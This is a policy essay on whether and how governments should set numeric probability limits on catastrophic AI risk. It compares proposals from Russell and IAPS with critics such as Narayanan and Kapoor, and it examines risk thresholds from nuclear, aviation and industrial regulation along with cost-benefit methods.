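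These enormous figures depend on the set-up, in which only one question in a hundred concerns an event rarer than 1%. A test made up of rare events would need far fewer questions. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters and none happens, the forecasts are suspect, because accurate ones would produce that result only about 5% of the time. But nobody has 300 disasters comparable to AI extinction to ask about, so the argument about track records is largely the same as the reference-class argument.

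Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such probabilities in principle, and they think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects have a role in policy. Their argument is strongest against a limit on the probability of extinction or loss of control, such as Russell's one in a hundred million, and weaker against a limit for large cyberattacks, because smaller incidents provide data, as Caputo and colleagues noted.

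Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with supporters of a legal ceiling about who bears the burden of proof. They place it on whoever wants to restrict AI, so an unreliable estimate counts against the restriction, whereas Russell would count it against the developer. A reader commented under the 2024 essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to make the danger worse. They recommend policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and the reader reasonably asked whether policies should also do good if the risk is high.

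### What Narayanan and Kapoor have written since

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, extended the argument to the effects of restricting AI. It argues that a government cannot reliably measure the benefits it gives up by restricting AI, or even be sure that restrictions reduce the danger. Licensing might leave a few companies supplying everyone, so that a flaw in one model would affect thousands of products. The paper favors resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm wherever it comes from.

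They applied this to model releases in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that a government needs a stronger justification when it acts on harm that has not yet happened, restricts toolmakers instead of the criminals who misuse the tools, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Licensing model releases would usually do at least the first two, and they think it would achieve little because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. They propose that governments instead screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and help hospitals and schools find flaws in their software. They concede that restricting access might help in the short run, and that the US government has a poor record of building resilience.

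Their position had not changed much by November. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will study, among other things, whether AI can automate AI research. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and want early warning of the effects. The four theses that sum up their view contain no probability of catastrophe. One is that resilience is the most neglected defence and "must become central".

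### False precision and hidden value judgements

A bad estimate can do more damage when stated as a number than when expressed as a vague worry. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people trust numbers because they usually come from a sound method. In the AI risk debate, they say, experts turn vague fears into precise-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

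In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint, that surveys asking experts for the probability of extinction conceal how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. In mid-2024 they asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. A limit on extinction risk alone would therefore not address most of what worries these researchers. This does not show that they think extinction unlikely, since someone who gives it a 5% chance may still worry more about fraud.

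A single risk figure can also hide a decision about how cautious to be. Suppose the law allows a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, and three equally credible experts put a model's risk at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. The middle estimate is a tenth of the limit, but the average, about 1 in 3,000, is more than three times the limit. The official who chooses between them decides whether the model passes, and anyone who sees only the final figure will not know there was a choice. A law could specify the average in advance, which would make the choice public but would not improve the estimates.

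Some people who want far more caution also dislike probability thresholds. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* collects strict limits from aviation, nuclear power and other fields, and argues that AI developers should accept much less risk than the builders of a skyscraper do. But it opposes regulation that calls for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

### Khlaaf and Myers West on weakened thresholds

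Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, severely criticise how AI companies handle risk, but they do not oppose numeric thresholds. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, and their main concern is military AI. They argue that developers have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering without its substance. In older industries, a safety case shows that a system, in a particular use, meets a limit that someone else has already set. Google DeepMind's framework instead derives targets from the safety case, so the company helps set the targets it has to meet.

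Khlaaf and Myers West's example of a proper threshold is the Safety Integrity Level, a grade for protective equipment such as an emergency shut-off. At the strictest level, the equipment may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it has to act. Engineers can test that claim, since about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure would support it with 95% confidence. They cannot test the probability of a worldwide catastrophe this way. Khlaaf and Myers West also insist that safety can be judged only for a specific use in a specific setting. Their thresholds would therefore be much better suited to a model that helps an army select targets than to a general-purpose model released to the public.

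Khlaaf and Myers West take their view of who should decide from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the mathematical analysis of risk. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with estimating the risk, and society decides whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West want civil society, legislatures and judicial bodies to deliberate together and decide how many deaths are acceptable. They therefore agree with supporters of a state-set limit that the public should decide. Narayanan and Kapoor also want decisions the public can accept, but they doubt that a government could justify a decision based on the probability of extinction.

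### How opponents would decide a release

Opponents of probability thresholds still need a way to decide whether a developer may release a model. A useful test case is the hypothetical system from the earlier worked example, which, with its safeguards, adds 0.9 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people.

A red line against giving novices serious help with biological weapons would block the system even with its safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of red lines to the treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines outright. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other leading researchers endorsed red lines at a meeting in Beijing. Their statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, says developers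 should show that a system will not cross the lines, and it accepts "quantitative guarantees" as one kind of proof. The Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign urged governments to agree on enforceable lines by the end of 2026.

The choice of red lines is still open. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), participants wanted red lines in seven areas, including loss of control, cyberattacks and human rights. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another said that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the danger people fear.

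Reviewers could instead judge a safety case without asking for a number. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that most safety cases about alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) rely on reasoning in words, and that safety engineers accept this method. Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, note that safety cases often end in a yes-or-no claim that releasing the system poses no "unacceptable risk". They found it difficult to quantify confidence in a case about cyber misuse, although they think trying to do so can improve the argument. Reviewers could therefore reach different verdicts on the invented system, just as they could disagree about Anthropic's word "significantly".

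If regulators prescribed safeguards, the developer could release the system once an inspector confirmed that they were in place. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, favour constraints on development and deployment that outsiders can verify and audit. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that rules about process can help produce evidence for later decisions. *Certified Safe* (2024) suggests that regulators might not need precise risk figures if they use the duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), provided they judge the risk to be below a clearly unacceptable level.

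A ban would stop developers from building the most advanced systems. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a draft treaty linked to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would require countries to halt work that materially advances towards superintelligence, because nobody knows when further progress would produce it. Uncertainty is thus a reason to stop under the treaty, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a reason not to restrict. Wrongly continuing would result in human extinction, while countries that wrongly stop would lose AI's benefits and might fall behind those that carry on.

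| Approach | Decision on the invented system | Yearly risk the system adds |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | Blocked | None |
| Safety case without a number | Depends on the reviewers | None, or 0.9 in 10,000 |
| Prescribed safeguards | Released | 0.9 in 10,000 |
| Ban on advanced systems | Not built, if the ban covers it | None |
| Resilience | Released | 0.45 in 10,000, if DNA screening halves every attempt's chance of success |

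### Whether the accepted risk has to be stated

Supporters of numeric thresholds reply that all these approaches involve accepting some risk, so governments might as well state how much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes the same point about companies, treating their capability thresholds as an "implicit risk tolerance".

The invented figures show why an unstated risk level can be a problem. Suppose the red line blocks any model that raises an attempt's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to more than 3 in 100,000. With five attempts a year, a model without safeguards just below the line would add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk. The blocked system with its safeguards would have added 0.9 in 10,000. The red line therefore permits the more dangerous of the two, and a regulator who never estimated the risk would probably not notice.

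But a regulator can calculate an implied level only if it knows the figures, and in practice nobody knows them and they change. If attempts doubled, the risk permitted under prescribed safeguards would double without any change in the law. Calling this level a "tolerance" is misleading, since nobody chose it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an order to state it would only produce another guess.

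Governments often control risks without stating how much they accept. A country can lower its speed limits without announcing a tolerable number of deaths, because the yearly count of road deaths shows whether the rules are working. Catastrophes are too rare to test rules this way. If a rule allowed a 1% yearly chance of one, a decade would still pass without a catastrophe about 90% of the time, and the rule would seem to be working. A stated limit would not solve this, because a decade without a catastrophe could not show that developers were meeting the limit either, but it would let people argue about what the government was trying to achieve.

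Vague wording is easier to fix. Jackson and colleagues warn that undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant" could lead to ever-shifting thresholds, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds "meaningful uplift" too imprecise for consistent enforcement. A regulator could instead define the threshold as a measured gain on a test, as the Berkeley thresholds do. An inspector could apply that rule to a release today, unlike a limit on the probability of extinction.

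Whoever sets the pass mark for the test still needs a rough idea of how much danger is too much. Officials could publish that estimate as an order of magnitude, with their reasons, and leave it out of the rule that decides each release. A government could regulate releases without publishing the estimate, but if officials later relaxed the pass mark, voters could not tell whether officials had learned that the models were less dangerous or had decided to accept more danger.

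## Candidate numbers and the industries they come from

Two proposals put explicit yearly probabilities on an AI catastrophe, and both base them on figures for other hazards. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), starts from limits on industrial accidents. Stuart Russell starts from figures for nuclear reactors or asteroids. Other writers on AI quote figures from aviation and space launch. The borrowed figures run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion, but they are hard to compare directly because they count different things.

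### What each industry counts

The American reactor figures in the table come from *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2025. The British nuclear figures agree with the bands for individual risk that the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set out in 2001. The other rows come from surveys that cite the regulators' documents.

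| Activity | Figure | Unit | What it limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, US | 1 in a billion | Per flight-hour | Failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing | Koessler and colleagues |
| Reactors, US | 1 in 10,000 | Per reactor-year | Core damage | NRC |
| Reactors, US | 1 in a million | Per reactor-year | Large release of radioactive material | NRC |
| Reactors, France | 1 in 100,000 | Per reactor-year | Core damage | *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* |
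| Reactors, France | 1 in 10 million | Per reactor-year | Large release | *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* |
| Nuclear plants, UK | 1 in 10,000 | Per plant-year | Death of a member of the public (unacceptable above this) | Koessler and colleagues |
| Nuclear plants, UK | 1 in a million | Per plant-year | The same (broadly acceptable below this) | Koessler and colleagues |
| Space launch, US | 1 in 10,000 | Per launch | Risk to the public as a whole | *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* |
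| Space launch, US | 1 in a million | Per launch | Risk to the most exposed member of the public | *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* |
| Major hazards, UK (1991) | 1 in 10,000 | Per year | An accident killing 1,000 or more | Anderson-Samways and colleagues |
| Hazardous facilities, Czech Republic | 1 in 10 billion | Per year | An accident killing 1,000 or more | Anderson-Samways and colleagues |

For an aircraft that flew all 8,760 hours of a year, aviation's limit would be about 1 in 114,000 per year, which is about eleven times stricter than the American figure for core damage. Without the units, it looks 100,000 times stricter. The total danger also depends on how much flying there is. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year, an invented round figure, and only just met the limit would have such a failure about once every 20 years.

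Aviation's limit of 1 in a billion is the same whether a failure kills ten people or 500. American guidance sorts failures into four grades of severity and requires each grade to be about a hundred times rarer than the one below it. The top grade, "catastrophic", covers any failure that causes multiple fatalities. The scale has no grade for anything worse than a plane crash, so a proposal that applies 1 in a billion to human extinction uses a limit set for far smaller losses.

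The reactor figures for core damage do not limit deaths, since core damage may harm nobody outside the plant if the containment building holds. A large release of radioactive material is closer to what the public fears, but countries define it differently. Japan's working definition is 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, enough to force people to move away for a long time. In *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, national goals for large releases range from 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year in Japan to 1 in 10 million in France and Russia. Some of that hundredfold gap may come from different definitions rather than different levels of caution.

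Britain's nuclear regulator also allows higher radiation doses from rarer faults. A fault expected more than once in 1,000 years may expose people outside the site to at most 1 millisievert, while one expected less than once in 10,000 years may expose them to up to 100.

### The American figure for a large release

Writers on AI disagree about the American goal for limiting large radioactive releases from nuclear reactors. Behrens and Özcan give it as 1 in a million per reactor-year and say operators have to demonstrate that they meet it. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* gives 1 in 100,000. The NRC's history supports the 1 in a million figure, but not the claim that it is a requirement.

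In April 1986 the NRC's advisory committee recommended that the chance of a very large release be below 1 in a million per reactor-year. The Commission's policy statement that August included the figure as a guideline for its staff to examine. The Commission had not defined "large", and its staff spent years trying to. One draft definition was a release that could quickly kill at least one person outside the plant. In 1993 the staff concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to serve, and the Commission let them stop working on one. NRC (1998), a staff paper, still describes the guideline as one proposed "for further study".

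The rival figure probably comes from combining two other American benchmarks. The NRC's staff used a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 10 chance that containment fails after core damage. Their product, 1 in 100,000, is a reasonable estimate of what the two benchmarks imply, but the Commission never adopted it in its policy statement.

The policy sets its numeric objectives relative to other risks. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of death from cancer caused by the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of cancer death from all other causes. The 1983 trial version used 50 miles, and some writers still quote that figure. The Commission also decided to use the mean of the uncertain risk estimate when comparing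 a plant with the objectives. A small chance that the true risk is very high therefore counts against the plant, whereas a median could hide it.

None of these numbers is a condition of a licence. The Commission uses the goals to judge whether its rules make reactors safe enough as a class. In 1990 it called the core damage figure "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for this purpose, but said risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. A law that refused permission to an AI model because its estimated risk exceeded a number would therefore go further than American nuclear regulation does.

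### The IAPS range for 1,000 deaths

Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted to replace vague wording in Anthropic's first scaling policy. The trigger for the policy's third safety level was a "significant increase" in the risk of catastrophic misuse, a phrase experts could interpret differently. The tentative trigger for the fourth was that AI had become the primary source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took this to mean that AI would have to create as much danger as everything else combined.

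One estimate puts the yearly chance of a bioweapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people, without any help from AI, above 1%. AI could therefore have added another 1% a year, roughly doubling the risk, before Anthropic's strictest safeguards applied. That is a hundred times the loosest limit found in other industries. The trigger for those safeguards would also move with the baseline. If advances in biotechnology raised the danger from other causes to 10% a year, AI's contribution could grow to 10% as well. A company could choose whichever published estimate of the baseline made its model look harmless.

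Anderson-Samways and colleagues proposed absolute limits based on a 2016 survey by Flamberg and colleagues of industries in several countries. The survey found that the highest tolerated frequency for accidents killing 1,000 or more people ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year. "Broadly acceptable" levels were generally a hundred times lower. Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively suggested that companies choose a threshold for the fourth safety level from the range of highest tolerated frequencies and set the threshold for the third a hundred times lower. A company that chose 1 in 10,000 for the fourth level would have 1 in a million for the third. Each threshold would cover one type of risk, such as biological misuse, and count only the risk above the baseline. Disasters killing 10,000 or a million people would have proportionally lower limits.

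In older industries, a tolerance usually applies to a plant with its safety systems working. The IAPS proposal instead applies the borrowed numbers to a model before safeguards and uses them to determine how strong the safeguards must be. Anderson-Samways and colleagues also want companies to keep reducing risk until it falls below a target set in advance, but they do not say whether the same numbers would serve as that target. A company could therefore apply every safeguard required at the fourth level without knowing how much remaining risk was acceptable.

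Neither end of the range is a good guide to what regulators now do. The loosest figure, 1 in 10,000, comes from HSE in 1991. HSE later tightened it tenfold to 1 in 100,000, and a proportional line through its 2001 criterion gives the same result. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, still uses the older figure for some purposes. The strictest figure is the Czech limit, which Flamberg and colleagues thought might be unrealistic for many of the sites it covers.

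Almost any case would depend on which figure in this range a government chose. The hypothetical AI system in the earlier worked example, with its safeguards, adds 0.9 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people. If the threshold limited this remaining risk, the system would pass at 1 in 10,000 but exceed HSE's later figure ninefold and the Czech figure 900,000-fold.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues acknowledge that their suggestions are very preliminary. They want a government body, such as NIST or Britain's technology department, or an industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum, to develop standard thresholds. An industry body could end the confusion between companies' definitions, but its members would be choosing from a millionfold range of thresholds, and the loosest would suit them best.

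### Russell's figure for extinction

Russell argues that if people accept a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of human extinction has to be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Whitworth quotes this reasoning in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, an interview from late 2025.

Russell's meltdown figure is much stricter than any regulator's goal for core damage in the table. It is 1,000 times stricter than the American benchmark and 100 times stricter than the French goal. Japanese utilities estimate their own reactors' core damage frequency at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, so those plants would not meet it either. The figure does match the French goal for a large release. According to Koch in *Germansplaining*, Russell told a conference in Munich that the accepted risk of a meltdown is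 1 in a million, which matches the American guideline for a large release. He may have been thinking of radiation escaping from a plant, not of damage inside it.

The correction matters if the argument really starts from reactors. Russell treats extinction as 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown. Applying that ratio to the American core damage benchmark would permit a yearly extinction risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. That is 1,000 times higher than the figure he proposes, and he would presumably reject it. He gives no reason in the interview for the ratio, which is small given how much the two death tolls differ.

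Russell has a second argument that does not depend on reactors. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his pre-trial testimony of 2 December 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. He said the risk from AI should be comparable to, or lower than, the background risk "from asteroids and so on", and that people would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". This is a better basis for the number because it compares two threats to the whole species. The argument still needs a reason why people should accept as large a risk from a company as they face from nature, and the answer depends on how societies decide what is acceptable.

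### From 1,000 deaths to 8 billion

The F–N limit line, F = C / N^a, gives a more systematic way to extrapolate from limits for industrial accidents to a limit for extinction. The loosest figure in the IAPS range, 1 in 10,000 per year for 1,000 deaths, can serve as the starting point. Extinction would mean eight billion deaths, which is 8 million times as many.

If the limit falls in proportion to deaths (a = 1):

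1/10,000 ÷ 8,000,000 = 1 in 80 billion per year

If it falls with the square of deaths (a = 2):

1/10,000 ÷ 8,000,000² = about 1.6 in a billion billion per year

The results from the two slopes differ by a factor of 8 million. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed giving slightly more weight to accidents with many early deaths, using a "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2. Using 1.2 as the exponent here would give an intermediate slope and a result of about 1 in 2 trillion. Disagreement over the starting figure widens the range further.

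| Yearly limit for 1,000 deaths | Limit for 8 billion deaths, in proportion | Limit for 8 billion deaths, with the square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (UK, 1991) | 1 in 80 billion | 1.6 in a billion billion |
| 1 in 100,000 (UK, later) | 1 in 800 billion | 1.6 in 10 billion billion |
| 1 in 10 billion (Czech Republic) | 1 in 80 million billion | 1.6 in a trillion trillion |

The loosest and strictest results differ by a factor of 8 trillion, although all of them follow from limits and slopes that engineers use. Even the loosest, a yearly chance of 1 in 80 billion, is hard to take literally. Over the age of the universe, it would add up to a total chance of only about one in six. If Russell is right that the asteroid risk is around 1 in 100 million, AI developers would have to keep the risk from their systems 800 times lower than that.

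Russell's own range is therefore 80 to 800 times looser than the proportional rule. The starting limit allows 0.1 expected deaths per year (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability), and the proportional rule keeps that figure constant however large the disaster. A 1 in 100 million chance per year of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 expected deaths per year, and a 1 in a billion chance amounts to eight. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, because it also prevents all future generations, would want a stricter limit for extinction than the proportional rule gives.

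Borrowing a limit on individual risk gives a much looser threshold. If AI had a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everybody, each person's risk would be at the edge of HSE's "broadly acceptable" band, yet the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year. Russell's number is at least a hundred times stricter than this individual limit and at least 80 times looser than the extended industrial limit. Industrial precedent cannot settle which of these is right, because the industries set their limits for accidents that leave nearly everyone alive.

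The industrial figures are more useful for the smaller disasters they were meant for. A cyberattack or engineered pathogen that killed 1,000 people would be about as deadly as the accidents HSE and the maritime regulators had in mind, and their figures for that death toll are within a factor of ten of each other. A government could reasonably begin with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 per year for an AI disaster of that size, but it would need a separate argument to set one for extinction.

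### Per model, per developer or for the whole world

The same limit can permit very different amounts of risk, depending on what it applies to. Suppose six developers each offer five models, each model creates three types of risk, and every risk is independent and just within a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year.

| The limit applies to | Number of separate allowances | Total chance of catastrophe per year | Total over ten years |
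|---|---|---|---|
| Each type of risk from each model | 90 | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| Each model | 30 | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| Each developer | 6 | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| The whole world | 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The IAPS thresholds apply to each type of risk from each model, although the total after safeguards would be lower than in the first row. Reactor goals likewise apply to each reactor rather than to all reactors combined. A hundred reactors that each just met the American benchmark would together have about a 1% yearly chance of core damage. This is tolerable partly because core damage rarely becomes a national disaster and partly because reactors are slow to build, so the total changes gradually, whereas a developer can release several AI models in a year.

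A limit for each model suits release decisions, which regulators most want to control, because the developer usually has one model to release and can test it beforehand. But every new model brings a new allowance, even if the old ones remain in use. A developer could also divide one general system into several specialised ones and claim an allowance for each. In 1985, the reactor committee guarded against a related problem by supporting the principle that no single accident or issue should use up more than about 10% of an objective.

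A limit for each developer closes that loophole. It would also cover models the developer uses internally and never sells, and dangers that arise when several of its models work together. But the total permitted risk would grow whenever a new company entered the market, and a large developer would have the same allowance as a small one. Two companies that merged would lose half their combined allowance, which would give them a reason to remain formally separate.

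The total risk worldwide is what matters to the public, so a government concerned about it would set that total first and then divide it. In the invented example, a worldwide limit of 1 in 10,000, shared equally among 90 risks, would leave about 1 in 900,000 for each. The shares would have to shrink as developers released more models, and one country could divide up only the part of the total that its own developers create. An explicit total would at least prevent a legislature from adopting a limit that sounds low for one model without noticing that 90 such risks add up to about 90 times as much.

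Other industries use units that reflect how much people use a product. Aviation's unit, the hour, would cause a problem for AI because a developer can run many copies of a model at once. If every copy's hours counted separately, 100,000 copies running all year would accumulate 876 million hours. At aviation's threshold of 1 in a billion per hour, the chance of at least one catastrophic failure would be about 58% a year. The threshold would then be reckless for AI, even though it might look like the most cautious one available.

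A risk limit can also be set per unit of benefit. The reactor committee's 1980 proposal set an upper limit of ten delayed cancer deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, with a goal of fewer than two. The committee chose the upper limit with coal in mind, since pollution from a coal plant producing the same amount of electricity would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people. The comparison works because a kilowatt-hour is equally useful wherever it comes from. AI has no such unit, because an hour of AI work designing a medicine is worth far more than an hour writing advertisements.

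### Yearly or cumulative

A risk looks smaller when it is stated per year than when it is stated over a longer period. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, the American standard for bridges accepts about a 1 in 4,300 chance of failure over a 75-year service life, or about 1 in 320,000 per year. American limits on cancer risk from air pollutants cover a whole lifetime.

Most public estimates of extinction risk from AI are cumulative, so they must be converted before they can be compared with Russell's yearly limit. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger, of Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, or a million times Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million. According to Koch, Russell compared the same limit in Munich with chief executives' estimates of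 about one in ten and said the difference was a factor of 10 million. That is right only if the one in ten is also yearly, though a millionfold excess would hardly be more acceptable. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, which Axios also reports, has no stated time period, so it cannot be converted.

Spreading a risk evenly over time makes sense for a reactor, which is about as dangerous one year as the next, but the danger from the first superintelligent system could fall mostly in the weeks after its developers start running it. If they had a 1% chance of losing control in those weeks and none afterwards, an analyst who averaged the risk over a century would get 1 in 10,000 per year, the loosest figure in the IAPS range. The same 1% risk would be 100 times a limit of 1 in 10,000 per release.

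American space regulators avoid this problem by limiting the risk of each launch, regardless of how often the operator launches. A government could similarly limit the risk of each major training run or release. It would also need a cumulative limit, because developers make many such decisions. A thousand decisions, each with a risk of 1 in 100 million, would carry a total risk of about 1 in 100,000.

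## Ways of deciding how much risk is acceptable

Limits for industrial accidents don't give a government a clear number for extinction risk, and they offer a wide range of numbers for smaller disasters, so it needs a procedure for choosing one. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in older industries mainly infer what people tolerate from the risks they already take, copy another industry's limit, or weigh costs against benefits. A government can also ask the public directly.

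### Inferring tolerance from behaviour

Chauncey Starr proposed the best-known version of this method in the journal *Science* in 1969. He assumed that society had found, by trial and error, a roughly acceptable balance between each technology's risks and benefits, so he could infer what people accept from past statistics. He measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure, and benefit by what people spent on an activity or earned from it. He concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those others impose on them. Accepted risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry eight times the risk.

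Most people exposed to an AI catastrophe have not chosen the risk, so Starr's findings imply that a limit for AI should be far below the risks people accept from skiing or motorcycling. But his cube rule, under which acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, would loosen the limit. If AI were ten times as beneficial as electricity, the rule would allow it a thousand times the risk, and developers could loosen their own limit by forecasting larger benefits.

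Behaviour is also poor evidence of which risks people tolerate unless they know about the risks and can avoid them. Someone who gives up driving is less likely to die in a car crash, but giving up chatbots doesn't protect anyone from an AI catastrophe. The popularity of AI products is therefore almost no evidence of how much catastrophic risk their users would accept.

People may put up with a risk, even a familiar one, without thinking it acceptable. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues asked 76 people, recruited through an American civic group, to judge 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought that current risks were too high. A regulator who treated those risks as the public's choice would therefore have accepted levels that the participants generally wanted lowered.

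### Acceptable compared with what

Fischhoff and several colleagues objected more broadly, in their 1981 book *Acceptable Risk*, that people accept options, not risks. An operation with a 5% chance of killing the patient may be a good choice if the disease kills half of those who have it, but not if a safer tablet works equally well. The operation's risk is the same in both cases, so knowing that risk is not enough to decide whether to have the operation.

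Suppose a developer can release a model now with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, or spend two years on safeguards and release it with a 1 in 10,000 chance. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would allow immediate release without requiring anyone to consider whether two years of earlier benefits are worth the extra risk. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would forbid both releases, even if the model would prevent more deaths than it risked.

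The objection still allows for a numeric limit, since a government can compare options first and then write the result into a rule. But the limit should change when the options do. The ALARP duty partly answers the objection because it requires an operator to consider safer alternatives even when the risk is already below the limit.

### Copying another industry

According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators appear to have reviewed limits used elsewhere and copied them. Copying is quick, and it lets officials point to an industry whose safety the public already trusts. It may also explain why many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. If they copied the figure from each other, their agreement is weak evidence that it is right. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people, and their limits on the likelihood of an accident with 1,000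 deaths vary by a factor of a million.

Maritime regulators used a more careful method, copying aviation's ratio of risk to benefit instead of its risk limit. They used company revenue to estimate how much benefit aviation provides for each death it causes, and applied the same ratio to ships. An example with invented figures shows how this might work for AI. If airlines earn $600 billion a year and kill 100 people, they earn $6 billion per death. An AI company that earns $60 billion a year would then be allowed ten expected deaths a year, equivalent to a 1 in 800 million chance each year of killing all eight billion people.

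Koessler and colleagues object that AI's benefits may include scientific advances that never appear in company revenue, which would make the limit too strict. The method can also make the limit too loose. If the company doubled its prices without losing customers, its revenue would double and it could impose twice the risk without providing any more benefit.

### Cost-benefit analysis

Koessler and colleagues think AI may be so unlike other industries that governments have to weigh its costs and benefits directly. The economist Charles Jones gives an example of such an analysis in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest case, advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can stop using the AI at any time and keep the living standards it has reached.

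Jones first puts a value on life. American estimates imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average yearly consumption. Another year of AI therefore costs 1% of six, or 6% of consumption, and brings a gain of 10%, so society should start. As people grow richer, extra goods matter less to them and a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the cost then equals the gain:

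1% × 10 = 10%

How soon this happens depends on how fast the value of extra income declines, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. In that case, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 times yearly consumption, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Setting 7c − 1 equal to 10 gives c = 1.57, so society stops when people are 57% richer than today.

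| γ | Wellbeing from each doubling of income | Consumption when society stops | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same as the last | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | Half the last | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | A quarter of the last | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2%, the first year would cost 12% of consumption, and society should not start using AI, whatever the value of γ. A small error in the estimated risk could therefore turn a recommendation to use AI for 40 years into one never to use it, and Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up".

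The answer also depends on whose income the analyst uses. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, a person with half the average American consumption would want to continue for about 11 years, accepting a total extinction risk of 11%, while someone with twice the average would not want to start. A limit based on American incomes could therefore be too strict for people in poor countries, who face the same risk but need the growth more.

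Jones then considers a one-time risk of extinction that society takes when it adopts AI. AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year and may also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | AI raises growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
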